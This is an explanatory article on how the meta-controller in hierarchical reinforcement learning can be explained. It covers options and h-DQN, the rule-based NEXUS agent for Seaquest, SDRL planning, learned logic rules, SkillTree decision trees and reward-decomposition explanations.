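# Explaining the meta-controller in hierarchical reinforcement learning

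## What a meta-controller does and what there is to explain

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make decisions on two or more levels. A high-level policy picks the next goal, such as reaching the surface of the water, and a low-level policy chooses the individual moves. The high-level policy is called the meta-controller, the manager, the meta-policy or the policy over options. In many systems it is a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why it picked one goal over another.

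### Policies, rewards and values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in discrete time steps. At each step it observes the environment's state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. A policy maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The agent searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by ten steps counts for about 0.35.

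The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Many agents compute Q for every available action and choose the action with the largest value. These values rank the actions and give the margins between them, but they do not indicate which features of the state produced the ranking.

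### Skills and the policy that chooses among them

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the two-level scheme its standard form. They call a skill an option and define it by three parts. The initiation set lists the states in which the skill may start. The skill's own policy picks the actions while it runs. The termination condition gives, for every state, the probability that the skill stops there. In their example, a skill for opening doors has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition that is met when the door is open, and an initiation set limited to states with a door. A single action counts as a skill that lasts one step.

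The meta-controller is then a policy whose choices are skills. It picks one from those that can start in the current state, the skill acts until its termination condition stops it, and the meta-controller picks again. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls this the call-and-return model. If g is the chosen skill and k the number of steps for which it runs, the value of choosing g in state s is

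Q(s, g) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) ]

The rewards r₁ to rₖ arrive while g runs, and each is discounted for its delay. V(sₖ), the value of the state in which g ends, is discounted for all k steps. E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

The number k varies with the distance to the door, random events in the environment, and the termination condition, which may be probabilistic. The meta-controller may therefore make one decision three steps after the last and the next one forty steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that decisions "may occur at irregular time intervals". A decision problem with equal steps is called a Markov decision process, and one with steps of variable length is called a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues show that adding any fixed set of skills turns the first kind into the second,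 which is why the equation has γᵏ where the ordinary one has γ.

The name "meta-controller" goes back to h-DQN, a system described by Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Its top network, the meta-controller, takes in the state and picks a goal. The lower network, the controller, takes in both the state and the goal and acts until it reaches the goal or the game ends. A third component, the internal critic, checks whether the controller has reached the goal and rewards it if so, while the meta-controller learns from the game's own reward. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Kulkarni and colleagues with this "meta-controller/controller framework". In such a system the meta-controller gives the low level a subgoal, whereas in Sutton and colleagues' approach it selects a separate skill.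 This difference matters little when explaining why the meta-controller made a particular choice.

### The submarine game

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that can shoot sharks and enemy submarines, pick up divers, and must surface before its oxygen runs out. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) divided the game into three skills: fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each skill is a neural network with its own reward function, so the surfacing skill is rewarded for surfacing rather than for the game score. The meta-controller's objective is the game score. They built several versions of the meta-controller, some with written rules and one as a pure neural network.

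Their agent differs from call-and-return in that the meta-controller chooses a skill again at every time step, so no skill has its own termination condition. Under call-and-return, once the meta-controller chose the surfacing skill, the submarine would keep rising until that skill ended.

An example with invented numbers shows that the meta-controller's choice can depend on the exact form of the high-level equation. Let γ be 0.9. Fighting takes three steps, brings a reward of 1 on the last step and ends in a state worth 5. Surfacing takes ten steps, brings no reward on the way and ends in a state worth 12, because the tanks are full. The equation gives about 4.5 for fighting and 4.2 for surfacing, so the submarine fights. The equation that Kulkarni and colleagues print for h-DQN adds up the rewards without discounting them and multiplies the value of the end state by γ only once, however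 long the goal took. With the same end values, it gives 5.5 for fighting and 10.8 for surfacing, so the submarine surfaces. Anyone who explains a choice by saying "surfacing had the higher value" has to know which of these quantities the network was trained to predict.

### Four questions

Suppose the submarine has been collecting divers and now turns upwards. An observer may want to know why the meta-controller chose surfacing over fighting. An answer would name the features of the state that led to the choice, such as the oxygen level or the distance to the nearest shark. But during training, h-DQN sometimes explores by picking a goal at random, with a probability that starts at 1 and, in one experiment, falls to 0.1 over 50,000 steps. If the goal was picked at random, an explanation that cites low oxygen is false, even if the oxygen was low.

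Another question is whether the meta-controller's internal state encodes information such as the oxygen level, the number of divers on board or an intention to surface soon. This state consists of activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and choice. A recurrent network also carries some of them from one step to the next as memory. Knowing what the activations encode does not settle why the meta-controller chose to surface, since a network may hold information that plays no part in that decision.

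A separate question is why the switch came now and not twenty steps earlier. Under call-and-return, the reason may lie partly outside the meta-controller. If the rescue skill stopped because the diver was aboard, its termination condition determined when the switch happened, and the meta-controller chose only the next skill. In the agent of Emunds and colleagues, the meta-controller reconsiders its choice at every step, so it determines both when to switch and which skill comes next.

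Finally, one may ask why the policy itself changed. For example, last week's version may have surfaced with a quarter of its oxygen left, while today's surfaces with half. The reason lies in the training data, the reward, or an edit that a person made, not in any single game, and finding it requires comparing the two versions.

### A switch is not a policy update

The word "update" makes the last two of these questions easy to confuse. When an agent "updates its plan", it may have ended one skill and started another under an unchanged policy, which is a switch. Alternatively, a learning step or the replacement of one version by another may have changed the policy itself, which is a policy update. An onlooker may be unable to tell the two apart, since in both cases a submarine that was heading for a diver now heads for the surface.

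The standard algorithms help to explain the confusion. In the version of Q-learning that Sutton and colleagues describe for skills, the agent revises its estimate each time a skill ends:

Q(s, g) ← Q(s, g) + α[ r + γᵏ maxᵍ′ Q(s′, g′) − Q(s, g) ]

Here r is the discounted reward collected while g ran, s′ is the state in which g ended, g′ is any skill that can start there, and α is the size of the learning step. Each update moves the estimate a little towards what the agent has just experienced. The policy update happens when the agent picks its next skill, but updating the policy and switching skills are separate operations.

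In h-DQN, the meta-controller learns more often than it switches goals. The published algorithm runs a learning step for the meta-controller's network after every low-level action, while the goal stays in place until the controller reaches it or the game ends. The meta-controller's policy may thus change many times between switches. Sutton and colleagues describe an agent that can switch skills without any further learning. At every step, it uses a value function it has already learned to compare the value of continuing its current skill with the value of choosing anew, and it drops the skill if choosing anew is worth more.

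Engineers who have kept the old version of the meta-controller can tell the two apart by giving it the same state, and the same memory if it has one. If the old version also turns to the surface, the situation explains the turn. If it continues towards the diver, and no random exploration is involved, the policy has changed. A policy can also be updated without a learning step. Emunds and colleagues propose, as future work, a mechanism that detects when a meta-controller's rules no longer suffice and uses a language model to generate new ones.

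### Explanations that convince and explanations that are true

An answer to any of the four questions can sound right but be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that actually produced the decision. They were writing about natural language processing, but their definitions require only a model and a decision, so they apply unchanged to meta-controllers.

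Emunds and colleagues show a scene from the game Seaquest in which an enemy is close and a diver is available to rescue. The meta-controller's learned value function rates fighting above rescuing, "likely as the diver is near the enemy", which is a sensible guess and is presented as one. In a companion scene, the diver is easier to reach and the meta-controller ranks the rescue higher, which fits the guess. But two scenes can differ in more than the diver's position. To find out whether that position made the difference, one would have to move the diver, leave everything else alone and see whether the choice changes. Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention.

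Asking people whether an explanation is good does not measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so their approval measures plausibility instead. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies, it will differ from what the model does on some inputs, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. There is still no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions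 and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

A controller can be explained in two ways. It can be readable by construction, so that its decision rule is itself the explanation, as with a short list of if-then conditions. If nobody can read the controller directly, one can compute a post hoc explanation, such as a heat map over the screen or a simpler model that imitates the original. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* that many papers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretability" for readable models and "explainability" for post hoc techniques.

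Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even when a model is built to be readable, its faithfulness still has to be verified. They recall that researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers by which some networks weight parts of their input, as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on this. A rule list that actually picks the skill has a stronger claim to faithfulness, because the rule that fired caused the choice. Someone still has to check whether oxygen is actually low when the program evaluates "oxygen low" as true, and whether the skill named "rescue divers" actually rescues divers.

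### Why hierarchy counts as an explanation, and where it stops

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning class hierarchical agents as interpretable. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list them alongside decision trees and logic rules, and note that the signal the high level uses to assign a subtask to the low level can serve as an explanation. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and counts 54 works with "inherently understandable" policies, of which the largest group, with 20 works, uses hierarchical policies.

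Sutton and colleagues note that a skill for picking up an object and a skill for putting it down may require different actions in the same state, so the state alone does not explain the action. For example, a submarine that moves upwards may be dodging a shark, approaching a diver or going for air, and an observer can tell which from the name of the active skill.

An option's name is helpful only if it matches what the option does, and it may not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an option "is not just a label" because it includes a policy and a stopping rule. Emunds and colleagues note that when agents discover their own skills, the skills often overlap, or the agent ends up using only one of them, so they gave each Seaquest skill its own reward.

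Even with well-separated skills, the hierarchy explains less than the classification suggests. Saulières acknowledges that researchers developed hierarchical learning for performance and generalisation, and finds that only 12 of the 20 works aim at interpretability. h-DQN, one of the other eight, was designed to improve exploration where rewards are rare. On a chain of six states that gave the full reward only after a detour to the far end, a simplified version without deep networks obtained about 0.13 per episode, compared with 0.01 for ordinary Q-learning. The full system's meta-controller is an ordinary deep network. Emunds and colleagues write that hierarchy identifies the active skill but "does not expose the decision process that leads to its selection". In the purely neural version of their own agent, an observer can see at every step that "surface" is active, but the only visible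 reason is that its Q-value was the highest of the three.

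## Meta-controllers written as rules, plans or decision trees

A high Q-value does little to explain why an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest chose to surface. Several research groups have tried to make such choices readable by writing the meta-controller as a list of rules, a plan or a decision tree, while leaving the individual moves to neural networks. The most detailed recent example is NEXUS (Neural Execution Under Symbols), a Seaquest agent by Emunds and colleagues.

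### One decision in NEXUS

NEXUS repeats the same procedure at every time step. A program turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions and attributes: the submarine, each shark, each diver, the oxygen level. Conditions written in ordinary code, such as "oxygen low" or "diver available", run on this list and determine which skills are open. The meta-controller picks one of the open skills. The neural network for that skill then computes a value for every possible move and makes the one with the highest value.

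Each skill's network learns from every step of play, including steps when another skill was in control. The rescue skill can therefore improve while the submarine is fighting.

Emunds and colleagues built three variants, which differ only in how the meta-controller picks. The neural variant has no conditions: a network rates all three skills and the highest rating wins. The symbolic variant has no such network, and the rules alone decide. The neuro-symbolic variant uses both. Its rules remove some skills, and the network chooses among those that remain:

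chosen skill = the g with the largest Q(s, g), among all g with c(s, g) = 1

Here c(s, g) is 1 if the condition for skill g holds in state s, and 0 otherwise. In practice, the program sets the value of every excluded skill to minus infinity so that the meta-controller never chooses it.

### The same state under each variant

The symbolic rules for Seaquest fit into four lines:

1. If oxygen is low or all divers are on board, surface.
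2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Suppose an enemy is close, a diver is within reach, the oxygen tank is nearly full and there is room on board. Under the symbolic variant, line 1 does not apply but line 2 does, so the submarine fights and the program never checks for a diver.

The neuro-symbolic rules always allow fighting. They allow rescuing if a diver is available, and surfacing if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. In this state the rules allow both fighting and rescuing, and the agent uses learned values to choose between them. *Intepretable Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Guidance*, a poster by Emunds, Blüml and colleagues on what appears to be an earlier version of the agent, shows a scene of this kind with values of 156.10 for fighting and 151.42 for rescuing, so the submarine fights. In another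 scene where the same two skills are allowed, the values are 273.32 for fighting and 277.47 for rescuing, so the submarine goes to rescue the diver.

The neural variant would also rate surfacing. If its network rated surfacing highest, the submarine would surface even with a full tank, because no rule would prevent it.

### Tracing a choice to one rule

Emunds and colleagues require the conditions of the symbolic variant to be disjoint, so no state may satisfy two of them. If Aᵢ is the set of states in which rule i applies, then Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

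"Enemy close" and "diver available" can both be true at once. The order of the rules makes them disjoint, because each "otherwise" adds the requirement that every condition above it is false. Written out in full, the rule for rescuing is "a diver is available, no enemy is close, oxygen is not low and there is still room on board". Exactly one rule applies in every state. Anyone who asks why the submarine is rescuing can look up that rule and work out what would have changed the choice, such as a shark coming close.

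The name of the active skill is not enough for this, because two rules lead to fighting. One applies when an enemy is close and the other when no other rule applies, so the submarine may be "fighting" with no enemy nearby. The surfacing rule applies if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. When both are true, the program stops checking once it finds that oxygen is low. A log of its checks would then show only low oxygen as the reason, although the submarine would have surfaced anyway because all divers were on board.

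### What the neuro-symbolic rules leave open

Emunds and colleagues describe the final choice in the neuro-symbolic variant as "only partially interpretable", and the two scenes on the poster show why. The rules left the same two skills open in both scenes, but the submarine did opposite things, so the rules cannot explain the difference. The difference comes from gaps of 4.68 and 4.15 points between learned values in the hundreds, and explaining those gaps is the same problem as explaining a fully neural meta-controller.

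This case is common. In Seaquest, the rescue skill was active on roughly 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps on which the rules allowed it, so the rules allowed it on about two thirds of all steps. Since the rules always allow fighting as well, the learned values determined which skill was used on at least two thirds of steps.

The learned part also affects how well the agent plays. When Emunds and colleagues replaced it with a random choice among the open skills, the score and progress towards the game's goals fell, more so in Seaquest than in the platform game Kangaroo. They held each random choice for at least 20 steps to prevent constant switching, so the test changed the timing of switches as well as the choices. Even so, a reader who knows only the rules is missing part of what makes the agent play well.

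### Counting rules and checks

To put a number on readability without asking people, Emunds and colleagues counted the rules, the conditions in them, and the average number of conditions that the program checks before it reaches a decision. They call this last measure the average decision path length:

average decision path length = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

Cₖ is the number of checks needed to reach outcome k, and n is the number of outcomes. In the symbolic variant, the four outcomes need 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3.

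The comparison system, NUDGE, uses logic rules to pick individual actions rather than skills. One of its Seaquest rules makes the submarine fire left if an enemy is visible and the submarine is at the enemy's depth, to its right and facing left. The 16 Seaquest rules have 46 conditions in total. A program that runs through them from top to bottom needs 1 check to reach the first rule and 46 to reach the last, with an average of 377/16, or 23.56.

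| Meta-controller or policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

The gap is large, and rules about skills are clearly shorter than rules about single moves, but the figures call for some caution because they count every outcome as equally likely, whereas fighting dominates actual play. They also leave out anything a network does in place of the rules. The neuro-symbolic variant gets the best score of the three, although its rules decide the least, because the count excludes the network that makes the final choice. NUDGE has rules for aiming, firing and dodging, but the NEXUS count includes no equivalent because a neural network does that work.

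### Scores, divers and seas without sharks

Emunds and colleagues tested the agents on two Atari games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, and on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her baby. They trained on 200 million frames for the Atari games and a billion for Crafter, and repeated each experiment with six random seeds. The baselines included PPO and PQN, two standard deep learning methods without a hierarchy.

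They chose the two Atari games partly because agents tend to find shortcuts in them. A Seaquest agent can collect points by shooting enemies and ignoring the divers, and a Kangaroo agent can do so by boxing monkeys on the lowest floor. Because both shortcuts raise the game score, they also measured divers rescued in Seaquest and progress up the platforms in Kangaroo, which the game manuals describe as the goals. They then removed all threats from both games and retested the same agents without retraining them.

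| Agent | Divers, normal | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo level completed, normal | Kangaroo level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47.3% | 40.5% |
| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 12.4 | 41.0 | 83.8% | 52.0% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 10.8 | 15.3 | 85.6% | 72.1% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110.0% | 101.7% |
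| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 101.7% | 118.3% |

On the normal games, all three NEXUS variants came closer to the manuals' goals than PPO and PQN did. In Seaquest, this did not lower their scores. The symbolic variant averaged about 2,229 points, against 1,361 for PQN.

The game without enemies is the more informative test. PPO, PQN and the neural variant of NEXUS all scored zero points there, while the symbolic variant rescued more than three times as many divers as before. A reader of its rules could have predicted the direction of this change, because line 2 never applies when no enemy is close, so the submarine goes for every diver it can. The neuro-symbolic variant gained less, likely because its rules still allow fighting when there are no enemies and its values were learned in a game with many sharks.

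The results were less favorable in Kangaroo, where the symbolic variant's level completion fell by more than 30 percentage points. Emunds and colleagues describe the drops there as small, which fits the neuro-symbolic variant better. When they removed the need to drink in Crafter, all NEXUS variants performed as well as before or better.

NEXUS did not perform best overall. BlendRL, which combines logic rules for actions with a neural policy, rescued more divers on average, but its results varied so much between runs (55.6 ± 43.0 without enemies) that the ranking is uncertain. NUDGE did poorly in Seaquest and very well in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the strong results of BlendRL and NUDGE on the simplified games to extensive hand-written logic, which they argue takes far more labour than a few rules about skills.

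### Where the rules come from

NEXUS gets its rules from the language model GPT-4o rather than learning them. Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the game manual and a description of the available objects, and asked it for skills, reward functions and a rule list. They then corrected the output by hand and published a list of the corrections.

For Seaquest, the model proposed four skills, including one for avoiding obstacles. The researchers dropped that skill and moved the penalty for losing a life into the fighting skill. The model's rule list put nearby threats before surfacing, and the final version reverses this order. The researchers also set the thresholds, counting an enemy as close within 40 pixels and oxygen as low below 10. For Crafter, they wrote the rewards themselves and moved combat ahead of eating and drinking. They derived all the neuro-symbolic rules by hand.

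A rule list therefore correctly explains why the submarine surfaced on a particular step, but not why the rule is there. Surfacing comes before fighting in the list because a person put it there. For an agent whose rules may change between versions, a record like this list of corrections is as useful as the rules.

It is also still unclear whether people understand NEXUS agents better. Emunds and colleagues use the complexity counts as a stand-in for understanding and leave a user study to future work.

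### Plans that a meta-controller scores

Lyu, Yang and colleagues used a readable top level before NEXUS, in *SDRL* (2018). A symbolic planner, which reasons over written rules about the world, puts subtasks into a sequence. A second component scores the subtasks, and the planner uses the scores to find a better sequence. They call the scoring component the meta-controller, although it shares the choice of subtask with the planner.

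The system needs two things from people. One is a set of rules about what each subtask requires and what it changes, for example that reaching the key without holding it results in holding it. The other is a function that looks at the screen and determines which of these symbolic facts are true. Given both, the system runs in a loop:

1. The planner finds a plan whose total score is higher than that of the previous plan. Subtasks that nobody has tried yet start with a very high score, so the planner is drawn to explore them.
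2. For each subtask in the plan, a neural network practises, and the system records how often it succeeded over the last 100 episodes.
3. The meta-controller turns this record into a reward. If the success rate is below 0.9, the reward is a large penalty. If it is 0.9 or more, the reward is what the environment paid for the subtask.
4. From these rewards the meta-controller updates ρ(s, g), its estimate of the long-run average reward of choosing subtask g in symbolic state s, and hands the estimates back to the planner.

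The quality of a plan is the sum of these estimates over its steps:

quality(plan) = ρ(s₁, g₁) + ρ(s₂, g₂) + … + ρ(sₙ, gₙ)

The loop ends when the planner cannot find a better plan. Lyu and colleagues prove that the last plan is optimal if the meta-controller's estimates converge.

They tested the system on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb down ladders, fetch a key and carry it back to a door. This takes more than 200 moves, and ordinary deep Q-learning often scores nothing. The networks learned 10 of the 13 possible subtasks, and the final plan used 7 of those. The agent reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million samples, while h-DQN did not reach that score reliably within 2.5 million.

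The scores also show why six of the 13 subtasks are missing from the plan. Three never became reliable, and two worked but did not lead to anything useful. The sixth, a walk from the lower right ladder to the left of a rotating skull, reached a success rate of 0.9 and then fell to zero, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Someone who saw only the plan might assume that all six were left out because they were not useful.

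In a smaller experiment, the best plan changes as the rewards change. A taxi on a five-by-five grid can deliver a passenger, collect a coupon worth 10 points, or do both, and it loses a point with each move. The reward for delivery starts at 50 points and falls by 5 with each new task. From the eighth task on, the best plan is to collect the coupon and leave the passenger. SDRL found this plan, whereas an earlier planning system with delivery fixed as its goal kept delivering. SDRL's revised scores record the reason for the policy update. But this record depends on a model of the world that people wrote by hand, and Lyu and colleagues present interpretability as a "qualitative metric", which they show through figures and do not measure.

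### Learning the rules from experience

Writing rules about the world takes expert labour. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Using Inductive Logic Programming*, Xu and Fekri (2021) had the agent learn them instead. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Their version gives each candidate rule a trainable weight and adjusts the weights until the rules predict what happened next in the agent's experience.

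In one test, a robot crosses a grid of 16 rooms, some of them behind coloured locks. It learned five rules. One amounts to "if the robot intends to go from X to Y, and X and Y are connected, it will be in Y next". The rules about locks are harder to read because they use two concepts that the method made up and labelled "invent1" and "invent2". Xu and Fekri plausibly interpret "invent1" as having obtained the key of a given colour and "invent2" as having opened the lock, but the method did not supply these meanings. As printed, the rule for "invent1" uses one variable for the key's colour in its condition and another in its conclusion, presumably by mistake, so a reader has to correct it before it makes sense.

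The rules also differ from those of NEXUS in that they describe what will happen if the robot heads for room Y, not why it chose Y. In the room test, the high-level agent still chose by learned Q-values, which it trained partly on experience simulated with the rules. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's choices depended more directly on its learned rules, because it used them to search a map of six locations for the best route, which went down to the key, back up and on to the door.

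Xu and Fekri report that their method needed around 30% fewer samples than SDRL and around 40% fewer than h-DQN in the rooms, and that it was about 50% faster than h-DQN on *Montezuma's Revenge*. They ran SDRL without its hand-written knowledge of how states change, one of the main things it relies on. The learned rules also carried over to new maps. On the largest one, h-DQN found no solution in 200 episodes, while their agent needed fewer than 100. People still had to provide the symbols and divide the world into rooms or locations.

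### A decision tree over numbered skills

NEXUS and SDRL both rely on people to define the skills. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead gets its skills from data and uses a decision tree to choose among them. The tasks involve robot arms. In one, the arm must open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, in that order.

The method has three stages. First, it cuts recordings of earlier robot behaviour into segments of ten steps, and a network learns to assign each segment to one of 16 skills (8 in one environment). A second network learns to reproduce the movements that go with each skill. Next, reinforcement learning trains a "soft" decision tree to pick a skill every ten steps. At each node, the tree computes

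probability of going left = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of all sensor readings, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Such a tree is trainable like a neural network, but every node mixes all the readings, so it is not easy to follow. The last stage therefore replaces it with a "hard" tree. The soft tree controls the robot for 1,000 runs, and a standard algorithm fits a tree to its choices in which every node compares a single reading with a threshold.

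Wen and colleagues let the hard tree control the robot, so that tree is the actual decision procedure rather than a post hoc explanation of the soft tree.

In the version of their results published in 2025, the hard tree had 64 leaves and made at most six checks per decision. After they discarded the less successful runs from its training data, it completed an average of 3.25 of the four kitchen subtasks named above, compared with 3.08 for SPiRL, a similar method with a neural meta-controller. On a harder kitchen sequence, SPiRL completed 2.82 subtasks and the tree 2.62. The tree scored higher on the CALVIN robot benchmark (3.00 to 2.80) and on an office-cleaning task (2.00 to 1.48). Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the tree appears to have performed about as well as the network. A decision tree fitted directly to SPiRL's behaviour grew to almost 1,000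 leaves and completed only 2.11 subtasks in the first kitchen task.

A tree with just three levels still completed 3.03 subtasks, and it fits on a single page. But its rules are statements such as "object coordinate 2 is at most −1.29, so use skill 7" (the skill number is invented here). To learn what the skill numbers stood for, Wen and colleagues ran each skill on its own and recorded which kitchen subtasks the robot completed. Individual skills contributed to several subtasks to different degrees, so they are hard to describe in words. This tree has about as many rules and checks as the rules of NEXUS, but a reader learns less from it.

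### Does the opacity only move?

One objection to all of these systems is that they make the top level readable by moving everything difficult into the parts that supply its inputs and carry out its decisions. The rule "if an enemy is close, fight" is simple because a detector has already found the enemy and a neural network will control the fighting.

The experiments on NEXUS mostly don't test the objection as it applies to the detector, because the agents received correct object lists directly from the game. Emunds and colleagues did simulate a faulty detector that missed each object 10% of the time and misplaced it by a few pixels. When a detection failed, the agent kept the object's last known position. In Seaquest, agents trained on clean data lost much of their score, though the symbolic and neuro-symbolic variants still rescued relatively many divers. Agents trained with the same noise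 lost little. In Kangaroo, the noise seemed to help.

These results measure performance, and an explanation can fail even when performance holds up. Suppose the agent's list still shows a shark at a position it has left. "Enemy close" is then evaluated as true, and the submarine fights. The explanation is faithful to the controller but wrong about whether an enemy is close.

The skills raise a similar problem. After the manual corrections, the skill called "fight enemies" earns a reward whenever the score goes up and a penalty when the submarine loses a life. But hits are not the only way to score, since the symbolic variant made more than 9,000 points in a sea without enemies. The skill can therefore earn its reward without fighting, and the penalty also encourages dodging, so the name is only partly accurate.

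Emunds and colleagues concede part of the objection. They distinguish three levels of decreasing transparency. The rules explain the choice of skill fully or in part, and anyone can read a skill's purpose in its reward function, but a neural network still chooses the individual moves. They claim to explain only the first two. Wen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the low-level policy "still lacks explainability". That sentence is not in the published version, where they give image inputs as a limitation instead.

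The reply is reasonable when the question is why the meta-controller chose a goal, and the readable reward helps by exposing the mismatch in "fight enemies". Nobody could have found that mismatch by reading a purely neural agent. But a reward function specifies what a skill was supposed to learn, and the network may have learned something else. Running each skill alone, as Wen and colleagues did with their robot arm, would test this directly and take little effort for three skills in Seaquest.

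## Explaining why a learned meta-controller chose a goal

When no written rule determines the choice of goal, an explanation has to start from the numbers that the meta-controller computes. Researchers have split these numbers by type of reward, drawn them as maps, and used them to identify the facts that a network weighted most. With each method, one has to ask whether the displayed numbers produced the choice. This is a separate question from whether the numbers are correct, because a network can act on a wrong forecast.

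### Splitting a value by type of reward

When a car in a racing game swerves, it may be heading for the finish or avoiding an obstacle, and a single Q-value for swerving does not distinguish the two. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue for splitting the reward. Designers often add up several amounts to make a reward, such as points for hits and a penalty for a crash, but the agent usually receives only the total. With reward decomposition, it receives each amount separately and learns a Q-value for each.

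They apply the idea to single actions. It also works for goals, because the return is a sum of rewards and one can sort the terms of a sum by type, however many steps the goal takes:

Q(s, g) = Q₁(s, g) + Q₂(s, g) + … + Qₙ(s, g)

Here Qᵢ(s, g) is the discounted future reward of type i that the agent expects if it pursues goal g from state s. To explain why it preferred g to another goal h, one subtracts type by type:

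Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, g) − Qᵢ(s, h)

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of these differences a reward difference explanation. In an invented example, surfacing scores 6 more than fighting for oxygen, 3 less for points and 1 less for divers. Its total is therefore 2 higher, and the list shows what the agent expects to gain and give up by surfacing.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Such a list can get long. One reward function for the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. One finds it as follows:

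1. Add up the sizes of all disadvantages. In the example, 3 + 1 = 4.
2. Collect advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total. Oxygen alone suffices, because 6 exceeds 4.

A second set contains the disadvantages that make every collected advantage necessary. To find it, one leaves out the smallest collected advantage, sums the rest, and adds disadvantages to the set, largest first, until their total exceeds this sum. In the example, oxygen is the only collected advantage, so the sum without it is zero and the loss of points alone exceeds it.

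The second set is more informative when there are several advantages. Suppose surfacing scored +3 for oxygen, +2 for safety from sharks and −4 for points (also invented). Neither advantage alone outweighs the loss of points, but together they do. The loss of points shows why oxygen alone would not have been a sufficient reason to surface.

"Oxygen alone suffices" describes expected rewards and does not establish that the agent reacted to the oxygen gauge. The network may have produced the +6 from the submarine's depth, or from something else that accompanied low oxygen during training. Only an intervention on the gauge would show whether the agent reacted to it.

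The agent also needs a separate reward component for oxygen. If it learned only from a total score, someone has to split that score into components and retrain the agent. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for part of this work. The model takes the code of a reward function and returns a version with separate, named components. A program can check whether these still add up to the original reward, but a person has to judge whether the names describe the components accurately.

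### Components that forecast the wrong future

If a meta-controller always picks the goal with the highest total value, the components of that value help cause its choice, because the choice depends on their sum. The components are also forecasts, and some training methods produce forecasts of things the agent will never do.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used reward components to explain a failure of HRA, an older method that trains each component as if the agent cared about that type of reward alone. They tested it in a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended, although one step up would have brought the treasure. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the gold component predicted extra reward for any move that kept the episode going, because an agent interested only in gold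 could still fetch it. The treasure component predicted that the treasure would still be available later. Together, these predictions led the agent to keep moving into the wall, and it never collected the rewards they predicted.

Their own method, drQ, makes every component learn from the choice that the agent as a whole would make next. Written for goals, the update is

Qᵢ(s, g) ← Qᵢ(s, g) + α[ rᵢ + γᵏ Qᵢ(s′, g⁺) − Qᵢ(s, g) ]

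This is the Q-learning update for skills, except that rᵢ counts only rewards of type i, and g⁺ is the goal with the highest total value in s′. For single actions and values stored in a table, the components provably converge to the correct values for the optimal policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the grid was small enough to compute the true values, and the estimates from the network version of drQ came very close to them, while HRA's stayed far off.

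HRA's components were still faithful in one sense, because they caused the agent to move into the wall. An engineer needs their values to repair the agent, but anyone who reads those values as a prediction of what the agent will collect would be misled.

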